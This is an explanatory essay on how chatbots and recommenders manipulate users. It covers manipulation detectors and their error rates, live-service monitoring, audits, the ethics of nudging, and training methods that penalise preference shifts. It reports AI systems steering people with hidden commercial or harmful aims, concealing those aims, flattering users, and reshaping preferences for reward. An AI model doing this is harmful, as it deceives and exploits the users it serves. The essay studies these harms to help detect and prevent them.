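Akbulut and colleagues also used a judge model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false urgency and false promises. The judge detected at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. The second figure matters for safety because a business could give a model a goal like this without asking it to manipulate anyone.

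Although one version used these cues more than three times as often, the two did about equally well at changing views on policy. However, the version told to manipulate strengthened more views in finance and did better on both measures of belief in health. The researchers didn't count the cues in finance or health because they had checked the judge's accuracy only on policy conversations. The evidence suggests that the number of tactics doesn't reliably predict success, but it doesn't show that the tactics never work.

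People changed their views less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped persuade them.

The counts are uncertain. On clear examples labelled by experts, the judge was right 95% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. On a small sample of these replies, the experts barely agreed with the judge, and agreed with the ordinary raters no more than expected by chance. If people can't agree on what counts as an appeal to guilt, their ratings can't establish whether its true rate is 6% or 12%.

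Results also differed between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a safety test on British volunteers may poorly predict the effects on users in Delhi.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between tactics and effects more directly. Its dataset, PUPPET, contains 1,035 conversations between GPT-4o and people in Britain and the United States. Each person picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges with the chatbot. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as promoting risky investments, some had a hidden benevolent aim, and others had no hidden aim.

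The researchers then used prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation to score every conversation, and compared the scores with how far each person's rating had moved. Eight of the nine scores had correlations close to zero, between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a simple rating of how persuasive the chatbot was overall, had a correlation of 0.14.

These detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language. The comparison also counted changes of opinion in either direction, so a person whom the chatbot annoyed into disagreeing counted the same as one it persuaded. But a company would learn almost nothing from such scores about how strongly its chatbot affects people.

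### What a moderate correlation allows

Shen and colleagues next asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the starting rating. The predicted changes in rating correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46, far better than the manipulation detectors did.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the prediction accounts for, so the best result accounts for about 21% (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Another way to read it is to imagine two conversations and ask which person's rating rose more. If the changes and the predictions follow a bell-shaped pattern, the chance of picking correctly is:

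½ + arcsin(r)/π

With a correlation r of 0.46, this comes to about 65%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 0.14 it is 54%.

That is a weak prediction for a single person. The language models were typically off by 20 to 22 points, while predicting the average change for everyone would typically be off by about 22, the standard deviation of people's changes. The models' predictions are therefore too inaccurate to justify telling a user that a chatbot changed their mind. Part of the correlation may come from the starting rating, because someone who begins at 95 can rise by only five points.

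A company could still use the predictions to decide which of a million conversations its staff should read first, or to compare two versions of a chatbot over thousands of users, where individual errors partly cancel out. Systematic errors do not cancel so easily. Llama 3.1 70B overestimated the average change by 2.8 points when it was given no personal details. The error was larger when the chatbot had a harmful aim, which would distort the comparison a safety team wants to make.

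Giving the models each person's demographics and personality scores helped one model and made little difference to the others. This fits the earlier evidence that knowing a few facts about a person adds little to a chatbot's ability to persuade them.

### How many of a detector's flags are right

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose that 2% of a service's conversations are manipulative, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. (These figures are invented.) In 10,000 conversations:

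- 200 are manipulative, and the detector flags 180 of them.
- 9,800 are harmless, and the detector flags 490 of them.

Only 180 of the 670 flags are right, or about 27%. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of conversations that are manipulative, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. If only one conversation in 1,000 were manipulative, fewer than 2% of the same detector's flags would be right.

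Such a detector is useful for choosing what people should read, since 670 conversations are much quicker to check than 10,000. It would be a poor basis for automatic fines. An auditor who knows the error rates can also estimate the total, by subtracting the expected false alarms:

p = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 2%

Here 0.067 is the share of all conversations the detector flagged. The estimate is sensitive to errors in the false alarm rate. If the auditor wrongly believed this rate was 6%, the same flags would give an estimate of 0.8%. It is therefore as important to check a random sample of the conversations the detector did not flag as to check those it did.

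Jiang and colleagues trained small language models to tell replies that exploit a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. On a test with equal numbers of both, the best detector was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it could also read the customer's message. General-purpose chatbots without training for the task averaged at most 62%, where guessing would score 50%. The trained detectors also worked on replies from models not used in their training.

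In a more realistic mix, where 9.1% of replies were exploitative, about two-thirds of the detectors' flags were correct, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Even that mix favours the detectors, since half of the assistants in it were instructed to sell something. The detectors also missed the most exploitative replies when customers were vulnerable, probably because comforting a distressed customer involves many of the same words as exploiting their distress. They did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training, so a detector that has learned to recognise pressure on people short of money may overlook pressure on lonely people.

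### Warning people as they chat

A detector that runs during a chat can warn people before they decide. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built one into a web browser, where an animated dog gives the warning. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used one of five dark patterns, such as flattering them or pushing a brand.

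Without warnings or explanations, people followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. Warnings shown when steering was detected cut this to 53.7%. Explaining the tricks beforehand had no clear effect. Warnings that made people type a response before continuing also had no clear effect, as people still followed 63.0% of the recommendations. However, each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

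This is more encouraging than the book experiment, where a general warning and a "Sponsored" label changed little. Timing may explain the difference, because the dog's warning was about a particular reply. The study doesn't show that people would still take notice of the warnings after months of use, when a large share of them might be false.

The experiment also shows why researchers can't rely on users to report manipulation. Participants could flag any reply that seemed manipulative, but 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged 4% of the flattering replies and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with flattery. The warnings that worked did not make people flag more replies or report greater awareness of manipulation afterwards, so a survey of users would have missed the warnings' benefit too.

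### Monitoring conversations on a live service

AI companies can study user conversations that outside researchers don't have. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using software that summarises patterns without showing the researchers what any user wrote. Two of the paper's four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher when people talked about relationships, lifestyle or health. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote a user's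 romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more.

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average. This real-world evidence supports the concern about training on users' approval, though people may also have good reasons for handing over a decision they find hard.

The study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, because most people don't come back to tell a chatbot how things turned out. A few did, and said they regretted sending messages Claude had drafted because the messages didn't sound like them. The rate is not an estimate of how often Claude manipulates people, because a person can hand over a decision without being manipulated. Transcripts alone also can't show what a person would have believed without the conversation.

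This kind of monitoring is better at tracking changes over time. Among conversations where users left feedback, the share with moderate or severe risk seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed or different people had started leaving feedback. A random sample of all conversations from each month would rule out the second explanation.

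### What outside auditors need

An auditor needs logs that represent all users. Complaints are a poor substitute because most people don't notice manipulation. A small sample can also easily miss harm to 2% of users. Summaries like those used for Claude could let an auditor study patterns without reading private messages, if someone independent can check how the software produced them.

Logs are more useful for identifying tactics than for identifying who is responsible for them. Jiang and colleagues trained a second detector to tell whether a sales push came from a business's instructions or from the model's default behavior. They measured how often it gave the higher score to the right reply in a pair, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. It did so about 95% of the time when the business stated its goal openly in the instructions. When the instructions also told the assistant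 to hide the goal and sound neutral, the rate fell to 61% on familiar models and 53% on new ones. Two people who tried a similar task on 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time.

Training on examples of hidden goals raised the score on new models to 84%, but an auditor can't collect examples of every way to hide one. Jiang and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, which is to make businesses register the commercial goals they give their assistants so that auditors can look them up. A register would still miss the shopping assistant that learned during training to hurry customers, so auditors also need to know what the training rewarded. The AI Security Institute also stresses openness about training.

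Auditors need to be able to run experiments to establish cause. Carroll and colleagues distinguish live audits, which study real users of a deployed system, from sock-puppet audits, which use fake accounts. By posing as a customer who is broke, an auditor can learn how an assistant treats poor people, but not whether it persuades them. Sock-puppet audits also typically break the service's terms of use, which exposes researchers to lawsuits. Outsiders can sometimes experiment with real users without the company's help. For example, researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds.

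Small effects call for a great many people. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each of two groups is:

n ≈ 16 × (σ / d)²

where σ is how much people vary and d is the average difference the experiment should be able to detect. With the 22-point variation found in PUPPET, detecting a 1-point shift takes about 7,700 people per group. If a chatbot moved only 2% of its users, by 20 points each, the average shift would be 0.4 points, and the experiment would need about 48,000 per group. Few universities can recruit that many, but a large platform can do it in an afternoon.

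Influence is also hard to measure because some effects may take months to appear. When a company tests which version of an assistant sells more, it rarely has a reason to ask customers in both groups six months later whether they are glad they bought what they did. Carroll and colleagues warn that executives may stop funding research that threatens revenue. An auditor who could choose the question, have the company run the test and publish the answer would not depend on executives' goodwill.

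## When it is acceptable to design a system to influence people

An auditor who could measure all of a chatbot's effects on its users would still have to decide which are acceptable. Anyone who proposes a limit also has to answer the objection that influence is unavoidable, since even a tutor has to choose a first exercise. Sunstein (2014), in *The Ethics of Nudging*, calls it pointless to object to nudging as such, because even the weather nudges people.

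The objection shows that influence is not wrong in itself, but not that every influence is acceptable. The director of a school cafeteria could arrange the food to improve pupils' health, at random, or to favour the supplier who pays the biggest bribe. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, compare the objection to arguing that killing someone is justified because everyone dies eventually. A designer who chooses an arrangement for its effect on people is responsible for that effect.

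Defenders of nudging add that people remain free to choose otherwise. Hansen and Jespersen reply that policymakers use nudges precisely where people tend not to exercise that freedom. Anyone can turn off autoplay on a video service, but a designer who turns it on by default is counting on most people to leave it on.

Any workable limit has to separate acceptable influence from manipulation. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed four tests, based on autonomy, welfare, publicity and consent.

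### Respect for autonomy

The argument from autonomy is that adults are entitled to run their lives by their own judgement, and that influence which bypasses their judgement makes them serve someone else's will. Designers should therefore avoid such influence even when it does no other harm.

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection. "Sufficiently" is deliberately loose, so a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice need not count as manipulative. He also considers manipulation an insult to dignity, because tricking a healthy adult treats them like a child or a puppet.

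*The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) describes a pension scheme called Save More Tomorrow, which asks employees to commit next year's pay rise to their pension. They agree much more readily than they would once the rise had arrived, because people find it hard to part with money they already have and easy to be strong-willed about the future. The scheme exploits both tendencies. Yet many employees already think they save too little, and it seems odd to say that helping them save more, as they intended, violates their autonomy.

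Bovens replies that the employee's decision is still not fully autonomous, because the date on which someone asks is not a reason to save. He compares the employee to people who add an expensive radio to a new car but would never pay that much for it a day later. Once someone points this out, they try to be more consistent. But he finds a nudge less worrying if it helps people reach a goal they already have by overcoming ignorance, inertia, weak will or squeamishness, and more worrying if it moves them towards something they would reject on reflection, even if society benefits. A designer therefore has to know the user's goals to respect autonomy in this sense.

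Scholars also disagree about the long-term effects of nudging. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) replies to his critics that nudged people fully retain their agency because they keep their freedom of choice. Schubert (2015) agrees that nudging hardly compromises autonomy, but thinks it may undermine people's ability to shape who they become. Bovens similarly worries about what he calls infantilisation, where people who are constantly nudged may become less able to look after themselves, though he admits that this is hard to test. Such effects matter little when one cafeteria nudges its customers, but they could matter a great deal when someone consults an AI assistant every day for years.

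### The user's own welfare

John Stuart Mill argued that ordinary people know far more about their own lives than any outsider can. Sunstein builds on this in a second argument, that manipulation will tend to leave people worse off if they usually know what is good for them and the manipulator either lacks that knowledge or has other aims. On this view, a designer may influence users only in ways that make their lives better. Sunstein also treats the choice to manipulate as a warning sign, because someone who wants to help can usually just explain.

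Sunstein himself supplies the best counterexample, a manipulator who is perfectly kind, knows everything relevant and never makes mistakes. On welfare grounds people should welcome this manipulator, but many would hate to live under one. He replies that real manipulators are rarely like this, so a norm against manipulation is a good rule of thumb even for someone who cares only about welfare.

That reply depends partly on the manipulator not knowing what suits the user, but an assistant with years of records might come to know better than its user which phone or bedtime would suit them. It would still have to serve its owner's interests. Sunstein thinks that healthy competition can restrain manipulative sellers, but he doubts that every market is healthy enough. Competition also does little to curb tactics that customers don't resent, such as the companion apps' "one more thing" reply.

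### The publicity test

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein borrow a principle from the philosopher John Rawls that bans a government from choosing any policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. A stricter version for designers would allow only methods that still work after people are told about them. Any other method depends on people's ignorance, and people can reasonably object when someone uses their ignorance to steer them.

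Subliminal advertising shows that disclosure is not enough. If a cinema chain announced that its previews contained hidden images, the audience still could not notice any particular image, and Sunstein thinks they could fairly object. Bovens therefore distinguishes announcing a type of influence from making each instance recognisable, and requires that a watchful person could, in principle, spot every instance. The cafeteria passes this test because customers can see where the salad is placed.

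The strict version, by contrast, forbids too much. According to Bovens, the quirks behind many nudges "typically work better in the dark". A sign explaining why the salad comes first might make fewer pupils take it, but that hardly makes it wrong to put the salad first. Bovens's requirement avoids this problem because nobody has to put up the sign. De Marco and Douglas also argue, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, that people may be able to resist a nudge even when it is hidden.

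Bovens's test is harder for personalised software to pass than for a cafeteria. A diner can see everything on the counter, but a chatbot's user sees only one reply, not what the chatbot would have written without a sponsor. The "Sponsored" label in the book experiment did not reveal that either. To pass the test, a company would have to give users a way to see what the sponsorship had changed.

### Consent before and after the change

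The case for consent rests on the idea that people's authority over their own lives includes the right to let others change them. A designer with a user's permission is exercising that right on the user's behalf, but without permission the designer needs some other justification. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. A smoker could ask an app for the same kind of help.

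A passenger can warn a driver of a crash without permission, so not all influence requires consent. It makes more sense to require consent only for influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. If that influence is covert, the person has to give permission in advance because, as Carroll and colleagues (2023) note, people can't consent to an influence they are unaware of. A smoker, for example, can agree to a kind of pressure to quit without knowing when it will come.

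Consent also covers only what the person agreed to. A smoker who asks an app for relentless pressure to quit has not agreed to be pressured into buying the app's own brand of nicotine gum. Sunstein accepts that a manipulator may sometimes infer consent from the circumstances, but the justification weakens as the inference becomes less reliable, and he suggests asking explicitly where there is a risk of error. Writing about legislatures, he also denies that a majority can consent for everyone. The same point applies to a company that defends a feature by showing that most users like it.

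People may also approve of a change only after it has happened. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified. In an opposite example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life he had wanted.

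Neither a person's earlier preferences nor their later ones should alone decide whether a system's influence is acceptable. Relying on the earlier preferences would protect Alice, but it would also lock people into whatever state they started in. If Bob, from the earlier example, had already been a conspiracy theorist when he started using the system, serving his starting preferences would mean showing him conspiracy theories forever. Relying on the later preferences would reward the system for changing people's preferences into ones that are easy to satisfy.

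A more promising approach is to look at how the approval came about. Bovens hesitates to call a change in preference genuine unless it fits the person's other preferences and lasts without the nudge. Sunstein observes that people who have been manipulated tend to feel used once they learn the full story. Together these points suggest a test in which the company stops the influence, explains how it worked and what the company gained, and asks the person some months later whether they still approve. A former smoker who was still glad to have quit would pass. Alice might not, if she learned that the assistant had calmed her fears because it was rewarded for her satisfaction. The test comes too late to prevent harm, and it can give the wrong result, since a manipulated preference may become a habit. But it is much better evidence than a satisfaction rating collected while the influence continues.

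### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose that systems find out in advance which changes people would welcome. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as disliking mushrooms but wishing one liked them. People also care how their tastes change, and are generally happy to develop new ones through learning and experience but not to have an outsider engineer them.

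Ashton and Franklin think that technical remedies for manipulation have neglected this. A system that avoids changing its users will also avoid changes they want, and causal analysis alone can't separate the two. Nor can a record of clicks easily tell a guilty pleasure from an ordinary one. Their proposal would work roughly like this:

1. The system tells the user what it thinks they like, such as musicals from the 1970s, and the user says whether that is right.
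2. Before recommending something, the system predicts how it would change the user's preferences.
3. It asks whether the user is comfortable with that change.

They compare the last step with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it.

The proposal relies on meta-preferences being more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change their wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change users' meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with their permission. A video service might spend months showing a viewer cheerful clips about people who stay up all night. Once she no longer minded watching until three in the morning, it could ask whether she would like more late-night recommendations, and she would say yes. Alice's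 assistant did much the same when it soothed her worries about food. Asking people which meta-preferences they would like to have doesn't solve the problem, since the system could influence those higher-level preferences too.

The second step is also hard. A system that predicted changes no better than the models in the PUPPET study would often ask people to consent to the wrong change. If it asked before every video, most people would soon stop reading the questions.

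Meta-preferences are still useful as a record of what someone wanted before the influence began. If a woman tells a video service in January that she wants to watch less, and by June she is watching more, the company can't easily claim that this is what she prefers. She must be free to change her mind, but the company should not suggest that she do so.

### What an adviser owes

The same tactic can be acceptable in one relationship and wrong in another. Sunstein sees nothing wrong with a job applicant who uses psychology to seem likeable, within limits, and he points out that everyone knows what a car advertisement is for. But a woman who studied psychology to steer her friends would be using them as instruments, which is inconsistent with friendship.

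A chatbot that a company offers as a helpful assistant is closer to a friend or a doctor than to an advertisement. Its users have asked for advice, so any consent they give to sales pitches by walking past a billboard doesn't apply. Someone who trusts an adviser will also take its silence about drawbacks to mean there are none worth mentioning. The adviser therefore has a duty to volunteer any fact that would probably change the decision, including who is paying for the advice.

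This duty is stronger when the system has more information than the customer. When Mill argues for leaving people to decide for themselves, he assumes that they have the relevant knowledge. They may have it about their own tastes, but a customer choosing a pension through an assistant may know almost nothing about pensions beyond what it tells them. People also mention debts or illnesses to get better advice, and a system that uses those details to push a sale exploits their openness, as the airline's assistant did to sell its voucher.

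According to Sunstein, children have a weaker objection to manipulation than adults do, and parents manipulate small children all the time, partly for the children's own good. He adds that autonomy and dignity still set limits. Parents are justified because they care for the child and know what the child needs, but this justification doesn't extend to a company that earns more when a child stays online longer. Since a small child can't give meaningful consent either, the company should have to show that its methods benefit the child.

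An adult in distress may also be unable to give reliable consent, and someone in danger may have no time to weigh arguments. Sunstein accepts that both facts can justify manipulation. A chatbot might be right to plead with a suicidal user to keep talking until help arrives. The same plea from a companion app to a user who wants to go to bed is not justified in this way, because nobody is in danger and the company gains from the extra time.

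### Four systems

The table applies the four limits to a tutor that builds motivation, a health app that plays on fear of loss, a chatbot that argues people out of conspiracy beliefs, and a shop assistant that favours a paying sponsor's product.

| System | Autonomy | Welfare | Publicity | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Passes if the praise is honest | Passes if pupils learn more | Passes | Needed from parents for young children |
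| Health app | Doubtful | Passes if the benefit outweighs the anxiety | Passes if users can see both framings | Passes if the user asked for pressure |
| Conspiracy chatbot | Passes if it argues from true evidence | Depends on the chatbot being right | Passes if it argues openly | Passes if the user raised the subject |
| Sponsored assistant | Fails | Depends on the product | Fails | Fails |

These limits all permit a good AI tutor, such as one that sets maths exercises a pupil can just manage and praises real progress. A teacher could explain these methods to the class without making them less effective. Bovens's account of genuine preference change also suggests that the company should measure whether pupils still choose to do maths after the points and praise stop. If they come back only to protect a streak of daily logins, they have learned to keep using the tutor rather than to want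 to do maths.

With the health app, autonomy and welfare can conflict. Suppose it warns users that skipping a check-up will triple their risk of dying from a disease. Sunstein discusses a similar warning in which the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Saying that the risk triples is as accurate as giving the two figures, but it frightens people far more. He considers such a warning mild manipulation, which might be justified if it saved a number of lives across a large population.

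He is less concerned about describing losses instead of gains, as when a government tells people how much money they lose by not saving energy, because they can still weigh the matter up. But he thinks it reasonable to say that banks manipulated customers to their detriment by urging them not to "lose" their overdraft protection, an expensive service. Both messages exploited the same fear of loss, so the technique alone can't settle whether the app is acceptable. Consent can help, since a user who chooses a setting labelled "push me hard" has little to complain about. Other users should see the actual risks beside the word "triple".

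The conspiracy chatbot is easier to defend when it works openly. Someone who asks whether the moon landings were faked wants an answer, so the chatbot needs no further permission to give one with evidence. If it instead slipped arguments into unrelated conversations for weeks, as the chatbot in the basic income experiment did, it would fail on consent and publicity even if most people approved of the goal.

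A supporter might reply that conspiracy videos manipulated these users first. Sunstein considers a similar defence of graphic cigarette warnings, that the government may use manipulation to counter manipulative advertising, and notes the objection that one wrong doesn't justify another. The defence is risky for a chatbot because its designers also have to be sure which beliefs are false. And since chatbots in the large British experiments tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive, a company that rewarded its chatbot for changing believers' minds might end up with one that made false claims to support true conclusions.

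The sponsored assistant fails three of the limits for much the same reason. The shopper asked for advice and got a sales pitch that was hard to recognise. If the company explained that the assistant praises the sponsor's product and looks for faults in the others, few people would follow its recommendations. It could pass only the welfare limit, when the sponsor's product happens to suit the buyer. Even then the sale may be manipulative, since, as Sunstein says, a person may be manipulated into buying a car and then enjoy it very much.

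### Whether a good outcome excuses the method

*Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (Sunstein, 2016), a later reply to commentators, separates what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it may be justified. A good outcome bears only on the last question, so the happy car buyer was still manipulated, and what remains to be settled is whether the seller was justified.

Sunstein's 2015 essay argues that even a highly manipulative act can be acceptable on welfare grounds if the manipulator is benevolent and well informed, though it remains objectionable on grounds of autonomy and dignity. Sunstein considers manipulation unacceptable when the manipulator is selfish or ignorant. His strongest example of excusable manipulation is the graphic cigarette warning, assuming it saves many lives that plain facts would not.

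That case suggests strict conditions for an AI system. The harm it prevents should be serious, and its designers should have tried honest methods and found them much less effective. The designers should gain nothing extra from the choice they steer people towards, and those people should still approve after a full explanation. A charity's app for quitting smoking could meet all of these conditions. A company that earns a commission on every sale, or more advertising revenue for every minute of use, can't meet the condition about gain. Its belief that users end up better off is also weak evidence that they do, because the company has a reason to believe it either way. Such a company should either persuade people honestly or get their explicit consent first.

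## Designing systems that do not profit from changing users

A company that wants to persuade people honestly can still produce a manipulative feed or chatbot, because training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the reward. Researchers have therefore tried to change how training rewards a system for influencing its users. Engineers can penalise influence, train the system as if its influence had no effect, or change whose judgement determines the reward. So far, the evidence for these methods comes from simulations and worked examples. Companies can also take simpler steps now, such as ranking posts by what users say they value and giving sponsors no influence over the model that writes the answers.

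### Penalising influence

To penalise a recommender for changing people's preferences, a company must first predict those changes, even though it records only clicks. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose making these predictions before the recommender goes live. They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and an item as another list, x. The user's engagement with the item is u · x, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

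The prediction works as follows:

1. The company gathers past records of which items each user saw and which one they chose.
2. It trains a neural network to estimate a user's preferences at the next step from everything that came before.
3. It uses those preferences to predict the user's next choice, and adjusts the network until the predictions fit the real choices.
4. It simulates the new recommender. The recommender offers some items, the network predicts the user's choice, that choice joins the user's history, and the cycle repeats.

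The third step needs a formula that links preferences to choices. Carroll and colleagues assume that people usually, but not always, choose what suits them best.

The company then compares the predicted changes with "safe" ones that it has reason to trust. The simplest safe case is no change at all, which the researchers call very crude because people's tastes change anyway. Their other option is how people would change if they could see all the available content and had full control over their own development. Nobody can observe that, so the researchers approximate it with a recommender that picks items at random.

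The distance between the two paths is:

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(safe)], summed over every step t

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses under the new recommender, uₜ the preferences the recommender has induced, uₜ(safe) the preferences on the safe path, and E the average over random outcomes. Suppose the first number in each list stands for crime news and the second for gardening. The user picks a pure crime story, (1, 0). Their induced preferences are (0.9, 0.1), and their safe preferences would have been (0.5, 0.5). The story scores 0.9 under the induced preferences and 0.5 under the safe ones, so this step adds 0.4 to the distance.

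The formula measures how well the chosen items would have suited the preferences the user would otherwise have had, which is not quite the same as how much the user has changed. If the same user had picked an article that was half crime and half gardening, (0.5, 0.5), both sets of preferences would have scored it 0.5, so the distance would be zero even though the user's tastes had changed.

To discourage a recommender from changing users' preferences, Carroll and colleagues trained it on the sum of three scores: engagement under the user's current preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. They tested it on simulated users who became more predictable when their tastes shifted in certain directions, so a recommender could gain by causing those shifts.

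| Recommender | Engagement, current preferences | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, preferences under random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(Some totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

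The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by pushing users towards one set of tastes, and it eventually chose items that they would originally have scored below zero. The short-term recommender did the same, but less strongly. The penalised long-term recommender kept users much closer to the safe paths. It got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised version, but only 8% less than the ordinary short-term recommender. A company that now ranks by immediate clicks might therefore lose less engagement by switching to the penalised recommender than one that already optimises for the long term.

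These scores rely on knowing users' true preferences, which is possible only in a simulation. When the researchers trained and scored recommenders with the neural network's estimates instead, the penalised one still scored higher. But the network overestimated the unpenalised long-term recommender's total as 7.17, when it was really 3.36, while its estimate for the penalised one was nearly right. A company using this method might correctly choose the safer of two recommenders and still badly underestimate how much the other would change people.

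The random baseline is also questionable. In the simulation, users who saw random items drifted too, in the opposite direction from users of the ordinary recommenders. A feed of random posts is a strange standard for how someone ought to develop. The penalty also applies to welcome changes, such as a listener coming to love opera because a music service introduced them to it.

An auditor would need the company's records from several past recommenders to check the predictions. The auditor could test whether the network predicts real choices that were not in its training data, but could never check the preferences themselves.

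### Training as if influence did not count

Engineers can also leave the environment as it is and remove the reward for influence from training. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, does this for parts of the world it calls delicate, meaning that they are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A reader's political beliefs are an example, because people disagree about which are better, and it may be unethical for a company to build a ranking of them into its software.

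The method has four steps:

1. The designers decide which parts of the world are delicate.
2. They draw a causal diagram and delete every path from the system's action to a delicate part.
3. They estimate how the delicate parts would develop if the system took some default action instead.
4. They reward each action by the result it would have had if the delicate parts had developed in that default way.

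In symbols, the system chooses the action a that maximises U(a, Z(ā)). Here ā is the default action, Z(ā) is the delicate state as it would develop under that default, and U is the resulting total reward.

Suppose a feed has to choose between an article about a burglary and one about gardening, and will show a crime story next. The burglary article has a 30% chance of a click and the gardening article 40%. The burglary article also worries the reader, which raises the chance of a click on the crime story from 20% to 50%. (These numbers are invented.) The expected clicks are:

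- **Ordinary training:** burglary 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8; gardening 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.
- **Path-specific training:** burglary 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5; gardening 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

Ordinary training teaches a recommender to show a burglary story rather than a gardening article because it counts the extra clicks that come from making the reader worried. Path-specific training scores the burglary story as if the reader had stayed calm, so the recommender learns to show the gardening article instead.

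The system can still respond to changes it did not cause. In the paper's example, a robot's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinarily trained robot pushes the person into the water and earns 10 points. A robot trained with the path-specific objective takes the long way round for 1 point, but if the person has already fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short path. A recommender trained this way could show more crime stories to someone who had become interested in crime on their own.

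Designers can model the default development by simulating a recommender they trust, applying a rule about how people usually change, or assuming that people stay as they are now. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues. Each reduced the drift in users' preferences by a similar amount, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. The researchers had not classed users' loyalty as delicate, because they thought it fine for a service to win loyalty by being good, so it grew as before.

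Preferences still drifted, as noted earlier, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, that is, if unplanned effects are unlikely to do harm. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when handled the right way but doesn't break when used as a mallet. People's political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, since many influences already pull them in different directions.

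A recommender may also change users without any incentive to do so. For example, if the articles that best fit a reader's current views also make those views more extreme, a recommender that chooses articles only for their fit would still radicalise the reader. A penalty like the one from Carroll and colleagues has an advantage here because it counts accidental changes as well as profitable ones.

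The path-specific method is also hard to verify. When a system influences users over more than one step, experiments alone can't measure the effects the objective depends on, even if the company has full access to its users. The designers have to simulate those effects or make further assumptions. They also need a way to observe beliefs, and they have to make a moral choice about what counts as delicate. An auditor could inspect the diagram and the training code, but would largely have to trust that the simulated people behave like real ones.

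### Choosing whose judgement counts

Both methods leave open which version of a person should judge a system that changes people. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in which version they use as the judge.

| Objective | How the system earns its score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person scores each step as they are at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
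| Final reward | The person at the end scores everything | Ignores earlier objections, so any change that ends in approval can pay |
| Initial reward | The person at the start scores everything | Can lock in their starting views, or leave their later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person scores as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that; can still reward bad influence |
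| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the person must develop exactly as they would have without the system | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step counts | Can reward clickbait; makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of judgements, which the designers consider correct, scores everything | Designers must decide which judgements are correct |
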